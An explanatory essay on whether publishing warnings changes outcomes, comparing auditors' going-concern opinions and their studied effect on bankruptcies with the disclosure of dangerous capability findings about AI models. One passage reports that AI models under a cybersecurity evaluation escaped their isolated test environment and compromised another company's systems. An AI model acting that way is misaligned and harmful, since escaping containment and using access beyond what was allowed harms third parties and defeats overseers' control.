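# Whether disclosing a dangerous capability finding changes the outcome it warns about

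## How a warning can change what it warns about

A public warning about a future harm can change the chance that the harm happens, because people act on the warning. Their actions may bring the harm closer, prevent it or make no difference. Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades. They have to tell the public when they doubt that a company will survive, and the company's survival depends partly on the people who read their warnings. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities now face a similar problem when they decide whether to publish their findings.

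Suppose a furniture maker has lost money three years running. It owes a bank $20 million and has enough cash to pay wages and suppliers until the autumn, provided the bank leaves the loan in place. In March, its auditor adds a paragraph to the annual audit report expressing substantial doubt that the company will last the year. The loan agreement requires accounts without such a paragraph, so the bank's loan officer declares a default and demands repayment. Suppliers hear of this and demand cash on delivery, and by June the company is bankrupt. The auditor's doubt was borne out, but the bankruptcy doesn't show whether the company would have failed without the warning.

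The clause in that loan is ordinary. Handler, Lee and Rubino (2023) write in *A Lender's Guide To Going-Concern Qualifications* that American loan agreements usually require the borrower to deliver audited accounts within 90 to 120 days, and require that the auditor express no doubt about the borrower's survival. Many agreements make exceptions, such as when the doubt arises only because a debt is about to fall due. So the auditor's paragraph does not necessarily put the borrower in default, and a lender with the right to call a default may prefer to use that right to open negotiations.

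### What auditors and AI evaluators publish

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's published statement that there is substantial doubt about whether a company will survive (in the US, for the next year). The name comes from the assumption behind nearly all company accounts that the business (the "concern") will keep going. The American rules are in *AS 2415*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The auditor first considers problems found in the ordinary audit, such as repeated losses, missed loan payments, suppliers refusing credit, or the loss of a main customer. If these together raise substantial doubt, the auditor asks how management plans to cope and judges how likely the plans are to work. If the doubt remains, the auditor must add a paragraph to the audit report saying so.

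An auditor may have to weigh a company's plan to borrow, which means judging whether credit will be available to it over the coming year. But the credit may depend on what the auditor writes, so the auditor's conclusion is in effect one of its own inputs. The warning also has no gradations, because the auditor must either state the doubt outright or leave the paragraph out. The PCAOB does not let an auditor write, for example, that there will be substantial doubt *unless* the company finds new finance. In *The Sharman Report*, published by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, a panel argued that this kind of all-or-nothing disclosure heightens fears of a disclosed doubt becoming "a self-fulfilling prophecy of failure".

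A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The evaluator may be the developer's own staff, an outside organisation or a government institute, and a positive result is called a dangerous capability finding. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes these evaluations from ordinary benchmarks, which measure how well a model performs a task, and from alignment tests, which measure whether it behaves as its makers and users intended. Even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if someone uses it to cause harm. A dangerous capability evaluation should measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to causing a particular harm, compared with the tools that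 actor already has.

Comparing what people can do with and without a model is harder than scoring the model on a benchmark, and the result depends on which obstacle the evaluator tests. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many people completed the whole sequence of steps. Cyberattacks have fewer physical obstacles. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

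### Three effects and four cases

The idea that a prediction can make itself come true is old, but the sociologist Robert Merton named it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a false belief and leads people to behave in a way that makes the belief true. His parable is about the Last National Bank, which was sound in 1932 until a rumour that it was insolvent led its depositors to demand their money. The bank could not pay everyone at once, so the rumour came true. Merton contrasted this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which does not affect the comet's orbit. A footnote describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not occur.

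Merton's requirement that the belief be *false* fits the auditor's case badly, because the furniture maker really was in trouble and an auditor who doubted its survival was not mistaken. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) drops that requirement and treats a belief as contributing to an outcome if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. By this test, a self-fulfilling warning makes the harm it describes more likely, whether or not the danger was real to begin with. A self-defeating warning makes the harm less likely, so it may look mistaken afterwards. A warning may also have no effect, like the astronomer's.

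A going-concern opinion could plausibly be any of these. It can cut off credit and drive away suppliers and customers, but Handler and colleagues point out that it may also force a borrower to talk to its lenders sooner than it wanted, and early talks may save a company that later ones would not. Researchers have paid much less attention to this possible benefit. Merton mentioned it only in a footnote, and Biggs set it aside for lack of space. In *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?*, Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues (2022) go further and assume in their model that an opinion never lowers the risk of bankruptcy. They call this assumption uncontroversial, which seems too strong if early talks with lenders ever work.

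The quantity at issue is the inducement effect, the change in the probability of an outcome that publishing a warning of it causes:

P(harm if disclosed) − P(harm if not disclosed)

Both probabilities belong to the same case at the same moment. If the furniture maker had a 50 per cent chance of failing with the opinion and a 30 per cent chance without it, the inducement effect was 20 percentage points. A self-defeating warning has a negative effect. (Papakostas and colleagues mostly use the term for the ratio of the two probabilities, though they also report the difference. A tenfold ratio can mean a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent or from 5 to 50 per cent, and lenders and employees would care which.)

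With hindsight, each company belongs to one of four cases:

| | Would fail if warned | Would survive if warned |
|---|---|---|
| **Would fail if not warned** | Harm either way | Harm only if not warned |
| **Would survive if not warned** | Harm only if warned | Harm neither way |

Across a group of companies, the average inducement effect is the share in the "only if warned" cell minus the share in the "only if not warned" cell. The other two cells do not affect it. An average of zero therefore does not prove that warnings are harmless. If warnings cause eight companies in every hundred to fail and save eight others, the average effect is zero, even though the warnings changed the outcome for sixteen companies.

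We can't tell which cell a real company was in, because it is either warned or not, and we see only the outcome that follows. One example is Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier. On August 11, 2025, its parent company declared substantial doubt about its own survival over the next year, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Spirit Airlines sounds the alarm on ability to stay in business* (2025). The statement came from management in a quarterly report, not from an auditor. Two weeks later, Spirit's largest aircraft lessor, AerCap, sent default notices on 37 leased aircraft, the financial news service ION Analytics reported. Spirit disputed the notices but had to disclose them, and when it did so on August 29, it also filed for bankruptcy. Spirit said the disclosure "could prompt other actions from other counterparties" and left it no choice, according to PaxEx.Aero's *Spirit returns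 to Chapter 11*.

Spirit may well have belonged in the "harm either way" cell, with the disclosure determining only when the harm came. The account that makes it look like a clear case of harm only if disclosed is the company's own, and Spirit was in poor shape before the disclosure. Yamat (2025), in *Spirit Airlines files for bankruptcy again*, notes that it had come out of its previous bankruptcy only months before.

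### Why skill and influence look alike

Nobody can observe the same company both with and without a warning. Comparing companies that received one with companies that did not is a biased substitute, because auditors warn the companies they think are weak. If the auditors judge well, those companies will fail more often whatever the auditors publish.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 struggling firms and that auditors issue going-concern opinions on 100 of them. Within a year 40 of the 100 have failed, and so have 18 of the other 900, which is 2 per cent. The gap between warned and unwarned firms is 38 percentage points. (The raw American gap is smaller but still wide: in the records for 2000 to 2014 that Papakostas and colleagues assembled, bankruptcy followed about 18 per cent of opinions and about 1 per cent of reports without one.)

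One possible explanation for the invented figures is that the auditors are skilled but nobody acts on their opinions. The auditors have private information that outside researchers cannot observe, such as confidential documents or a close view of how the managers behave, and they used it to pick out 100 especially weak firms. Forty of these firms were going to fail anyway, and the opinions had no effect.

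Alternatively, the auditors may have no skill, and their choice of 100 companies may be no better than random. If 2 per cent of all companies would fail anyway, two of the 100 would have failed without the warning. But lenders believe the auditors' opinions and withdraw their loans, which causes another 38 to fail.

A third scenario gives the same figures. The auditors are very skilled, and 80 of the firms they warn about are heading for failure. The opinions prompt managers and lenders to start talks early, which saves 40 of those firms.

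| | Warned firms that fail | Unwarned firms that fail | Warned firms that would have failed without the opinion | Inducement effect on warned firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, no influence | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 40 | 0 |
| No skill, harmful influence | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 2 | +38 points |
| Great skill, helpful influence | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 80 | −40 points |

A researcher who has only the lists of opinions and failures sees just the first two columns of numbers and cannot tell the stories apart, yet the stories justify opposite policies. Abolishing the opinions would change nothing in the first story, prevent 38 failures in the second and cause 40 more in the third. In general, the gap between warned and unwarned cases equals the effect of the warning on the warned cases plus the difference in risk that already existed between the two groups. In the three stories, the 38-point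 gap breaks down as 0 + 38, 38 + 0 and −40 + 78.

An experiment would separate the two parts. Biggs describes one design that psychologists used on schoolteachers. They picked some pupils at random, persuaded the teacher that these pupils had unusual promise, and compared their results with those of their classmates at the end of the year. Because the selection was random, any difference must come from the teacher's belief. Researchers who study going-concern opinions have to rely on assumptions about what the auditors privately knew, because no one is going to publish such opinions on randomly chosen companies.

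The example also shows why accuracy is a poor test of a warning that may prevent harm. Researchers usually score auditors on two kinds of error. A false alarm (type I misclassification) is a warning that no failure follows, and a missed failure (type II misclassification) is a failure without a prior warning. In all three stories the auditors have 60 false alarms and 18 missed failures, so they score the same whether they caused 38 sound firms to fail or rescued 40 firms.

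The problem gets worse as the auditors' influence grows. If the helpful auditors had saved all 80 of the doomed firms, none of the 100 would have failed, every warning would count as a false alarm, and the auditors would look incompetent. If the harmful auditors had frightened off every lender, all 100 firms would have failed and every warning would have come true. Merton had recognized this trap, in which the prophet cites the course of events as proof of having been right all along. It is fairer to judge a warning by whether the evidence available at the time justified it. The PCAOB takes roughly this view, at least for missed failures. It holds that auditors are not responsible for predicting the future, and that a company's collapse after a clean report does not by itself show that the audit was bad.

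### How disclosing an AI finding might do harm

Even the misleading comparison is mostly impossible to make for AI models. Dozens of companies fail every year, and each going-concern opinion has a date by which the company has either survived or failed. A dangerous capability finding concerns something that an unknown person, or the model itself, might do at some unspecified time. If publication leads the developer to tighten its safeguards and no attack follows, the record looks the same as if there had never been any danger.

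Disclosure could make things worse in three ways. First, rivals who learn what a model can do may hurry to match it and spend less on safety. Second, attackers may be able to use the details of how an evaluator got a model to do something dangerous. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) raises this worry about detailed evaluation transcripts, which might reveal hazardous information. Third, disclosure could cause commercial losses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside assessors who work inside AI companies, lists legal, reputational, security and intellectual property risks among the downsides of publishing findings. The developer bears much of that risk, and it often employs the evaluator or controls the evaluator's access to the model.

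## Whether American going-concern opinions cause bankruptcies

*Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson, Fargher and colleagues, 2013) counted 396 bankruptcies among American listed companies from 2000 to 2010. Auditors had issued a going-concern opinion before 238 of them (60.10 per cent). Auditors issued 14,055 such opinions over the same years, and in 98.31 per cent of cases the company did not go bankrupt in the following year.

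Papakostas and colleagues used a narrower sample of 20,773 firm-years (one firm in one year) from 2000 to 2014. It includes 1,535 going-concern opinions and 522 bankruptcies, 282 of which followed an opinion.

| | Broad sample, 2000–2010 | Narrower sample, 2000–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 14,055 | 1,535 |
| Bankruptcies | 396 | 522 |
| Bankruptcies that followed an opinion | 238 (60%) | 282 (54%) |
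| Bankruptcy rate after an opinion | 1.7% | 18.4% |
| Bankruptcy rate without an opinion | roughly 0.3% | 1.2% |

The 0.3 per cent figure is only a guide, because its denominator assumes 5,000 clean audit reports a year. The numerator is the 158 bankruptcies in the broad sample that came without an audit warning.

Bankruptcy after an opinion was about eleven times as common in the narrower sample as in the broad one. The difference probably comes from which companies were included, not from better auditors in the narrower sample. The two samples contain almost the same number of bankruptcies a year, 36 and 35, but the broad one has about 1,280 opinions a year and the narrower one about 100. Nearly all the extra opinions must have gone to companies that hardly ever file for bankruptcy, and these are probably very small. Papakostas and colleagues needed share prices, daily returns and short-selling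 figures (a measure of how many investors are betting against a share), which are missing for companies whose shares barely trade. Many of those companies have almost no revenue and get an opinion year after year. When the money runs out, they may close without filing for bankruptcy because they owe too little to make a court case worthwhile, and each year's opinion then counts as a false alarm.

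Carson and colleagues call their figures "consistent with" the idea that opinions are self-fulfilling. They are, but this is a weak test of the idea, because skilled auditors who influenced nobody could produce the same pattern, as in the invented example of 1,000 struggling firms.

The raw figures do limit how much harm the opinions could have done, however, because opinions can't have caused more bankruptcies than followed them. In the broad sample, they caused at most 238 bankruptcies within a year of being issued, or about 22 a year, and the average inducement effect on warned companies was at most 1.7 percentage points. In the narrower sample, the effect was at most 18.4 points. The figures don't usefully limit the good that opinions did, since the warning may have saved the company in any of the 13,817 cases where it survived.

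### Why there is no clean comparison

Without an experiment, researchers can match warned and unwarned companies on debt, cash and share price, but not on the auditors' private information.

Another option is to use an instrument, something that changes the chance of a going-concern opinion but has no other connection with bankruptcy. The obvious candidate is the auditor's strictness, but companies and auditors choose each other. A company that expects trouble may look for a lenient firm, and a cautious audit firm may turn risky clients away. If auditors were assigned at random, any difference in bankruptcy rates between the clients of strict and lenient auditors would have to come from the opinions, but without random assignment it could also come from these choices. Papakostas and colleagues therefore doubt that a valid instrument exists.

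The American rules require an opinion when there is "substantial doubt", which has no numerical threshold. If they required one whenever some score passed a fixed value, researchers could also estimate the effect by comparing companies just above that value with companies just below it.

### Modelling what the auditor knew

Papakostas and colleagues therefore ask how large the inducement effect would be under different assumptions about how much more auditors know than the public. They do not try to measure that private information.

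The model includes about twenty publicly observable facts about each company, such as its size, debts, cash, profits, share price, credit rating, audit fees and how many years it has used its auditor. A single hidden variable, U, represents everything else that affects both the going-concern opinion and bankruptcy. A high U means that the company is in worse shape than its public figures suggest. It makes an opinion more likely, and it makes bankruptcy more likely whether or not the auditor issues one. The opinion may also have its own effect on whether the company goes bankrupt.

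The standard tool for this kind of problem is a pair of linked equations called a bivariate probit model. Each company has two scores, and an event happens when the relevant score is above zero:

- The auditor issues an opinion if β₀ + β₁x + e₁ > 0.
- The company goes bankrupt if α₀ + α₁x + γG + e₂ > 0.

Here x stands for the public measures, and G is 1 if the auditor issued an opinion and 0 otherwise. The terms e₁ and e₂ are whatever the public measures leave unexplained, and the correlation between them, ρ, represents private information. If ρ is high, the companies that surprise outsiders by getting an opinion are also the ones that surprise outsiders by failing. The number γ is the push towards bankruptcy that comes from the opinion itself. The model then gives both of the probabilities in the inducement effect:

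P(bankrupt if warned) = Φ(α₀ + α₁x + γ)

P(bankrupt if not warned) = Φ(α₀ + α₁x)

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts a score into a probability. If γ is 0.5, a company with a score of −2 has a 2.3 per cent chance of failing without an opinion and a 6.7 per cent chance with one. For a weaker company, with a score of −1, the chance rises from 16 to 31 per cent. The same γ therefore adds more percentage points to the chance of failure when a company is already weak.

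The data don't contain enough information to separate γ from ρ. Among companies with identical public figures, each was either warned or not and either failed or not, which gives four proportions. These must add up to one, so only three are independent, but the model has four unknowns: the baseline chance of an opinion, the baseline chance of bankruptcy, γ and ρ. Researchers who use the standard model get the missing information by assuming that the unexplained parts follow a normal distribution, that each public measure has a linear effect, and that γ and ρ are the same for every company. Nothing known about auditors justifies those assumptions, and different ones could give a different answer.

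Papakostas and colleagues drop most of these restrictions. They estimate the three observable numbers for each company with Bayesian additive regression trees, a machine-learning method that adds together many small decision trees (100 in this case) and doesn't assume straight-line relationships. Then they choose a distribution for U, which leaves three unknowns for each company: its chance of getting an opinion, its chance of failing if warned and its chance of failing if not warned. They solve for these, then repeat the process with other distributions for U. This sensitivity analysis produces a range of answers, each based on a different assumption about U.

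### How the answer depends on the assumption

The table gives average results over all 20,773 firm-years. The "spread" is the standard deviation of U, so a larger spread means the public figures are a poorer guide to a company's real condition. The column for no opinions equals the column for opinions minus the difference.

| Assumed private information | Bankruptcy rate if every firm were warned | Rate if no firm were warned | Difference (percentage points) |
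|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none (spread 0.1) | 11.5% | 1.5% | 10.0 |
| Moderate (spread 0.5) | 5.96% | 1.84% | 4.12 |
| Large (spread 1) | 2.90% | 2.20% | 0.70 |
| Large, mostly bad news (spread 1.05) | 2.60% | 2.32% | 0.28 |
| Large, mostly good news (spread 0.88) | 4.87% | 2.03% | 2.84 |

When the assumed spread doubles from 0.5 to 1, the estimated risk difference falls from 4.1 to 0.7 percentage points. It falls to 0.3 points under a skewed distribution in which the auditor's private news is three times as likely to be bad as good. The statistical uncertainty is small by comparison, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.7 to 5.6 points for a spread of 0.5 and 0.4 to 1.1 points for a spread of 1. More data of the same kind would therefore not settle how large the effect is.

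These averages include thousands of healthy companies that no auditor would have warned, but the table also allows a rough estimate for the companies that auditors did warn. The actual bankruptcy rate in the sample was 2.51 per cent. If it would have been 1.84 per cent without any opinions, the opinions that auditors issued added 0.67 points, or about 140 of the 282 bankruptcies that followed an opinion. The same arithmetic gives about 200 if auditors had almost no private information, about 65 with a spread of 1, and about 40 if the private news was mostly bad. Opinions may therefore have caused between a seventh and nearly three-quarters of the bankruptcies that followed them.

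Papakostas and colleagues conclude that at least some companies appear to have gone bankrupt because of an opinion, and that private information "would have to be extreme" to rule this out entirely. The main question is whether a spread of 1 is extreme. Suppose a company has a 2 per cent chance of failing when the auditor has no private news either way. Bad news of one standard deviation raises that chance to 6 per cent if the spread is 0.5, and to 15 per cent if the spread is 1. Under a normal distribution, about one company in six has private news at least that bad. An auditor who has read the bank's letters and watched the finance director struggle to pay wages may well know something that raises the chance of failure this much, so a spread of 1 doesn't look extreme.

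U also covers everything the measures leave out, whether secret or public. None of the measures records when a company's debts fall due or whether it has already broken the terms of a loan. The theme park company Six Flags received an opinion and went bankrupt within the year, yet the researchers used its public figures to estimate that its chance of failure without an opinion was only 3.7 per cent (with a spread of 0.5). One case proves little, but we would expect cases like this if the measures missed a good deal.

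There is also some reason to think that the auditor's private news is mostly bad, because managers like to publish good news and delay bad news. The auditor might sometimes know of a rescue that the company can't yet announce, but this is probably rarer. If the private news is mostly bad, the smallest estimate in the table deserves more weight than it would as just one of several scenarios.

The standard probit model gives another hint, since it estimates ρ from the data and puts it at 0.42. Papakostas and colleagues convert this into a spread of 0.49, close to the row with a 4.12-point effect. But the conversion doesn't match the formula they give when they set up their model, in which the square of the spread is ρ/(1 − ρ). By that formula the spread is about 0.85, and interpolating between the rows puts the effect somewhere around one or two points. (The 0.42 depends on the model's questionable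 assumptions, so it is no more than a hint.)

Underestimating the spread of U can lead to large errors. In one of the researchers' tests on simulated data, the true effect was 28 points, but they estimated an effect of 50 points when they assumed that U had a variance of 1 instead of its true variance of 3.

Another approach is to calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the whole association. The usual measure is the E-value, which for a risk ratio RR is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). In the raw figures of the narrower sample, warned companies failed 14.7 times as often as unwarned ones, which gives an E-value of about 29. Roughly, a hidden factor would have to be 29 times as common among the warned companies and also multiply the risk of bankruptcy by 29. Jerome Cornfield and other statisticians used an early version of this argument in 1959 to defend the evidence that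 smoking causes lung cancer. It was persuasive because nobody could name a strong enough hidden factor. The argument is weaker for going-concern opinions because auditors are paid to look for hidden facts that would both justify an opinion and lead to bankruptcy.

An earlier working paper, *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions* (Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues, 2016), shares three authors with the later one and also tried to separate forecasting from influence. Some accounting researchers have since cited it as showing that opinions hasten bankruptcy. The later paper's claims are more guarded. The two papers use much the same public measures, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

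### Why the average risk ratio misleads

Papakostas and colleagues estimate that, with a spread of 0.5, an opinion raises the average risk of bankruptcy from 1.84 to 5.96 per cent, a little more than threefold. They report their main results as risk ratios, which look far more dramatic. The average ratio at the same spread is 33.9, which could be misread as a 34-fold increase in risk.

The difference comes from companies that were in almost no danger. Apple in 2001 is the clearest example. The researchers estimate, again with a spread of 0.5, that it had about a 0.1 per cent chance of going bankrupt without an opinion and a 2.4 per cent chance with one. Those figures give a ratio of about 24, but the ratio they report is 247, with a 95 per cent interval from 11 to 1,392. It is so high because they average the ratio across many plausible versions of the fitted model. In some versions Apple's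 risk without an opinion is close to zero, which makes the ratio very large, and a few such ratios can dominate the average.

Blockbuster, the video rental chain, had a ratio of only 4.2 in 2009, but its estimated risk rose from 2.9 to 10.7 per cent. That rise of 7.8 points, the measure that matters to lenders and staff, is more than three times Apple's, so the opinion was much more dangerous to Blockbuster. Blockbuster also actually received an opinion, whereas the estimate for Apple is hypothetical and relies on stretching the model to a kind of company that auditors hardly ever warn.

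### An effect that could not be negative

None of the estimates in the table could have come out below zero, because Papakostas and colleagues assume that an opinion never lowers the risk of bankruptcy. Their method therefore can't detect a self-defeating warning. If opinions on balance saved companies, the researchers would most likely have got a small positive number, so the 0.28 points in the mostly-bad-news row could be either a slight harmful effect or a helpful one hidden by this assumption.

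This also changes how to read the conclusion that private information would have to be extreme to rule out induced bankruptcies. The researchers had ruled out the alternative before they looked at the data, so an interval that lies above zero isn't evidence that opinions do harm. The evidence is the size of the estimates, which depends on the spread.

They also assume that the observed failure rate is at least as high among warned companies as among unwarned companies with the same public figures, and justify this by saying that opinions never reduce the risk of bankruptcy. But the assumption could hold even if opinions rescued many companies, as in the invented example above, where skilled auditors save 40 firms.

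When the researchers fitted the standard probit model, in which an opinion can help, some of the estimates were negative. They took this to mean the model was unreasonable. They may be right, because their version uses the same γ for every company, so the estimates should share a sign. They also found in simulations that the standard model is unstable in samples of about this size. The negative estimates are therefore poor evidence that opinions help, but they don't justify ruling out that possibility.

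Hardies, Vandenhaute and Breesch suggest in *An Analysis of Auditors’ Going-Concern Reporting Accuracy in Private Firms* that a going-concern opinion might help a company avoid bankruptcy, making the opinion a self-defeating prophecy. This could happen through the early talks with lenders that Handler and colleagues describe. Many recent loans have so few conditions that a lender may be able to start these talks only if the borrower breaches the requirement for a clean audit.

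Bankruptcy is also an imperfect measure of harm, because an American company can file for it to cut its debts and keep trading. An opinion might push a company to file while it still has money to reorganise, when it would otherwise have shut down two years later. The data would count this as a bankruptcy caused by the opinion, even though filing early might have saved employees' jobs.

### How an opinion could lead to bankruptcy

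If opinions do cause bankruptcies, the damage should be greatest where creditors have the most power to act on them. Papakostas and colleagues looked for groups of companies with unusually large estimated effects. They used a spread of 0.5, so their estimates are probably too high, but the comparisons between groups are still of interest. Debt was the most important factor. The average effect was 12 points among companies whose liabilities were more than about 1.1 times their assets, compared with 3.1 for the rest. Among the less indebted companies, it was 6.2 points for those with an S&P credit rating and 2.5 for those without.

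The researchers find this reassuring because they had not set up the model to single out debt or ratings. It gives some support for a harmful effect, but less than it seems to. In any probit model, the same increase in the risk score raises the probability of failure more for companies that are already closer to failing, as heavily indebted companies are. A large effect could therefore appear in that group even if creditors gave the opinion no special attention.

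Feldmann and Read found in 2013 that S&P tends to downgrade companies after a going-concern opinion, which could explain why ratings matter. A downgrade can make borrowing more expensive and may breach other agreements. But rated companies also differ from unrated ones in ways that could matter more. They often sell bonds to many investors, and renegotiating with hundreds of bondholders is harder than renegotiating with one bank.

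Papakostas and colleagues cite Chen, He and colleagues (2016), *The information role of audit opinions in debt contracting*, as evidence that loan agreements often raise the interest rate automatically after an opinion. However, that study's main results are about the terms of new loans. HKUST (2018), the authors' university in Hong Kong, summarised them. The study covered American companies that had received at least one modified audit opinion between 1992 and 2009. Modified opinions include going-concern opinions and milder notes about matters such as accounting changes. Interest margins on new loans were on average 0.17 percentage points higher after a modified opinion of any kind, and 1.07 points higher after a going-concern opinion. The loans were also smaller and more likely to require collateral, and lenders relied slightly less on conditions tied to the company's accounts.

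On the furniture maker's $20 million loan, an extra 1.07 percentage points of interest would cost $214,000 a year. That would hurt, but it would rarely bankrupt a company that could otherwise have carried on. But the study could only include companies that got a loan, because a company that every bank refused after its opinion has no new interest rate to record. The figures therefore leave out the cases where the opinion did the most damage.

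Chen and colleagues told HKUST that they "do not claim causality". They think lenders respond to a going-concern opinion because it contains private information that is not available elsewhere. If so, the lenders' reaction is evidence both that opinions have influence and that auditors know things outside researchers don't. That extra knowledge makes the estimated inducement effect shrink. The influence and the knowledge are hard to separate, because an auditor could not cause a bankruptcy by publishing a doubt if lenders thought the auditor was ignorant.

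Better evidence for the direct route comes from loan agreements. Menon and Williams (2016), in *Audit Report Restrictions in Debt Covenants*, studied clauses that forbid a borrower to receive a going-concern opinion. They expected such clauses to be more common when the borrower's credit is weaker and the loan is longer. This would be sensible for lenders, but it would make the effect harder to measure. The clauses would be in the agreements of the companies most likely to receive an opinion, and those companies would be more likely to fail than companies without the clause even if no auditor issued one.

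### Crises, analysts and a court ruling

If the harm comes through lenders, it should vary with conditions in the credit market. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* (Gleason, Nagle and colleagues, 2022) compared American companies that had received a going-concern opinion with others in similar financial distress. The warned companies were more likely to be bankrupt a year later. The gap was wider around 2002, the year of several large accounting scandals and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for auditors. It was not wider during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

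Gleason and colleagues treat the basic gap as confirmation that opinions are self-fulfilling, but they matched companies on visible distress, so the gap could still come from what the auditors knew privately. The timing also fits the self-fulfilling explanation poorly. An opinion should have been most dangerous in 2008, when banks were short of money and had every reason to call in doubtful loans. However, credit may have been so scarce that distressed companies failed with or without an opinion, which would narrow the gap. The change in 2002 is just as ambiguous. Lenders may have started to take opinions more seriously after the scandals, or auditors may have started to examine their clients more closely and become better at identifying the ones that would fail.

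*Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction* uses forecasts by another group of informed outsiders, the analysts who follow companies for investors. Among American companies from 1992 to 2018, a going-concern opinion was associated with a 20 to 56 per cent higher probability of bankruptcy, after allowing for what analysts had forecast, how far they disagreed and how wrong they had been. Opinions therefore contain information that analysts lack. But the result doesn't establish that opinions cause bankruptcies, because it could arise either from auditors seeing confidential documents or from banks panicking at the opinion.

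The closest thing to an outside influence on going-concern opinions was a court ruling in Delaware, where many American companies are registered. The ruling increased the duties of managers and directors towards creditors when a company is nearly insolvent. *Third-Party Consequences of Changes in Managerial Fiduciary Duties* finds that auditors then issued more going-concern opinions on nearly insolvent Delaware companies than a comparison with other companies would have predicted. The researchers think managers had stopped pressing their auditors so hard for a clean report.

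The ruling is not a valid instrument because directors with stronger duties to creditors may take fewer risks or negotiate sooner, and either would change the chance of bankruptcy regardless of the auditor's opinion. Still, false alarms, meaning opinions not followed by bankruptcy, became more common after the ruling. If an opinion usually pushed a company near insolvency into bankruptcy, many of the extra opinions would not have been false alarms. The increase is hard to reconcile with opinions having a very large effect on bankruptcy, at least for companies that would not have received one before the ruling. It doesn't exclude an effect of a few percentage points, which would be difficult to detect among so many survivors.

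## The same opinions in Britain, Australia, Belgium and Japan

Outside the United States, researchers have mostly used a simpler method than Papakostas and colleagues did. They compared the failure rates of companies that received a going-concern opinion and companies in similar financial trouble that did not. In Britain and Australia, they found no difference.

Citron and Taffler (2001), in *Ethical Behaviour in the U.K. Audit Profession*, studied distressed British companies whose audit reports appeared between 1986 and 1993. Companies with a going-concern warning were no more likely to fail than companies without one, and three-quarters of the warnings were followed by another set of accounts rather than by failure. They concluded that the degree of distress explained both the warnings and the failures.

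Carey, Geiger and O'Connell (2008), in *Costs associated with going-concern-modified audit opinions*, matched every Australian company that received its first going-concern opinion between 1994 and 1997 with distressed companies that had clean reports. They also found no evidence that an opinion made failure more likely. Counting only first opinions helps, because a company that gets the same opinion every year has already survived one, and its lenders learn little from the next.

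### What matching can rule out

Matching controls for visible weakness but not for the auditors' private information. Warnings based on that information should go to companies that are more likely to fail, so it can't explain why the warned companies didn't fail more often.

If auditors picked out companies whose risk of failure was 10 points higher than their figures suggested, and those companies still failed no more often than others with similar figures, the opinions must have lowered that risk by 10 points. The British and Australian results could therefore mean that auditors knew little beyond the public figures and their opinions had little effect, or that auditors knew a good deal more and their opinions helped. Auditors may also have withheld opinions from the companies they thought a warning would destroy. The companies they did warn would then have been the sturdier ones, and the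 results would be little guide to how an opinion affects a fragile company.

Small samples could also hide an effect. If a quarter of the companies fail in each of two groups of 100, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +12 percentage points. That range includes every average effect Papakostas and colleagues estimated for America, from 0.3 to 10 points. A comparison of that size could show that opinions don't usually cause companies to fail, but it could easily miss an effect of five points.

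A gap sometimes remains after matching. In a doctoral thesis, Frey (2014) matched listed German companies on measures of distress and on their estimated chance of getting an opinion, and found that an opinion made the business more likely to end. The effect was absent during the global financial crisis, much as Gleason and colleagues found no wider gap in America in those years. Frey reads the main result as support for the self-fulfilling prophecy. But private information alone could produce a positive gap, so a positive gap is weaker evidence of harm than a zero gap is of harmlessness.

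### Worse after the warning in Belgium

Two Belgian studies point the same way as Frey's. Gaeremynck and Willekens (2003), in *The endogenous relationship between audit-report type and business termination*, studied private companies and allowed for influence in both directions, so that the risk of failure could affect the audit report and the report could affect the risk. They found that companies in difficulty tended to get an unfavourable report, and that their difficulties then became more severe. (The study covers all reports that were not clean, which is a wider group than going-concern opinions.)

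A company might decline after the report because lenders reacted badly to it, or because the auditor had seen the decline coming. A more useful finding is that the self-fulfilling effect held for bankruptcy but not for voluntary liquidation, in which the owners decide to close the company. Creditors can push a company into bankruptcy, whereas owners know how their business is doing without an auditor's opinion. The difference therefore fits the idea that opinions do harm through lenders. But auditors may also be better at predicting bankruptcies than liquidations, because they can see unpaid bills and may not know that the owners plan to retire.

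Vanstraelen (2003), in *Going-concern opinions, auditor switching, and the self-fulfilling prophecy effect*, also found that an opinion significantly raised the probability of bankruptcy in Belgium, where companies are financed mainly by debt. Opinions should do the most harm there if lenders are the ones who act on them.

From 2000, Belgian auditors had to check whether their clients met two financial and legal criteria that determine when a company's directors must discuss its survival. Carcello, Vanstraelen and Willenborg (2009), in *Rules rather than discretion in audit standards*, found that after the change auditors missed fewer failures among private companies but raised more false alarms. As with the Delaware ruling, the extra false alarms are hard to reconcile with a very large inducement effect.

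The fall in missed failures could reflect better auditing, but it could also happen because the opinions themselves cause bankruptcies. Suppose 100 companies fail, 60 of them without warning. If auditors then issue more opinions, and these push another 20 companies into bankruptcy, 60 of 120 failures are unwarned. The rate of missed failures has dropped from 60 to 50 per cent, although the auditors haven't foreseen any failure they would previously have missed.

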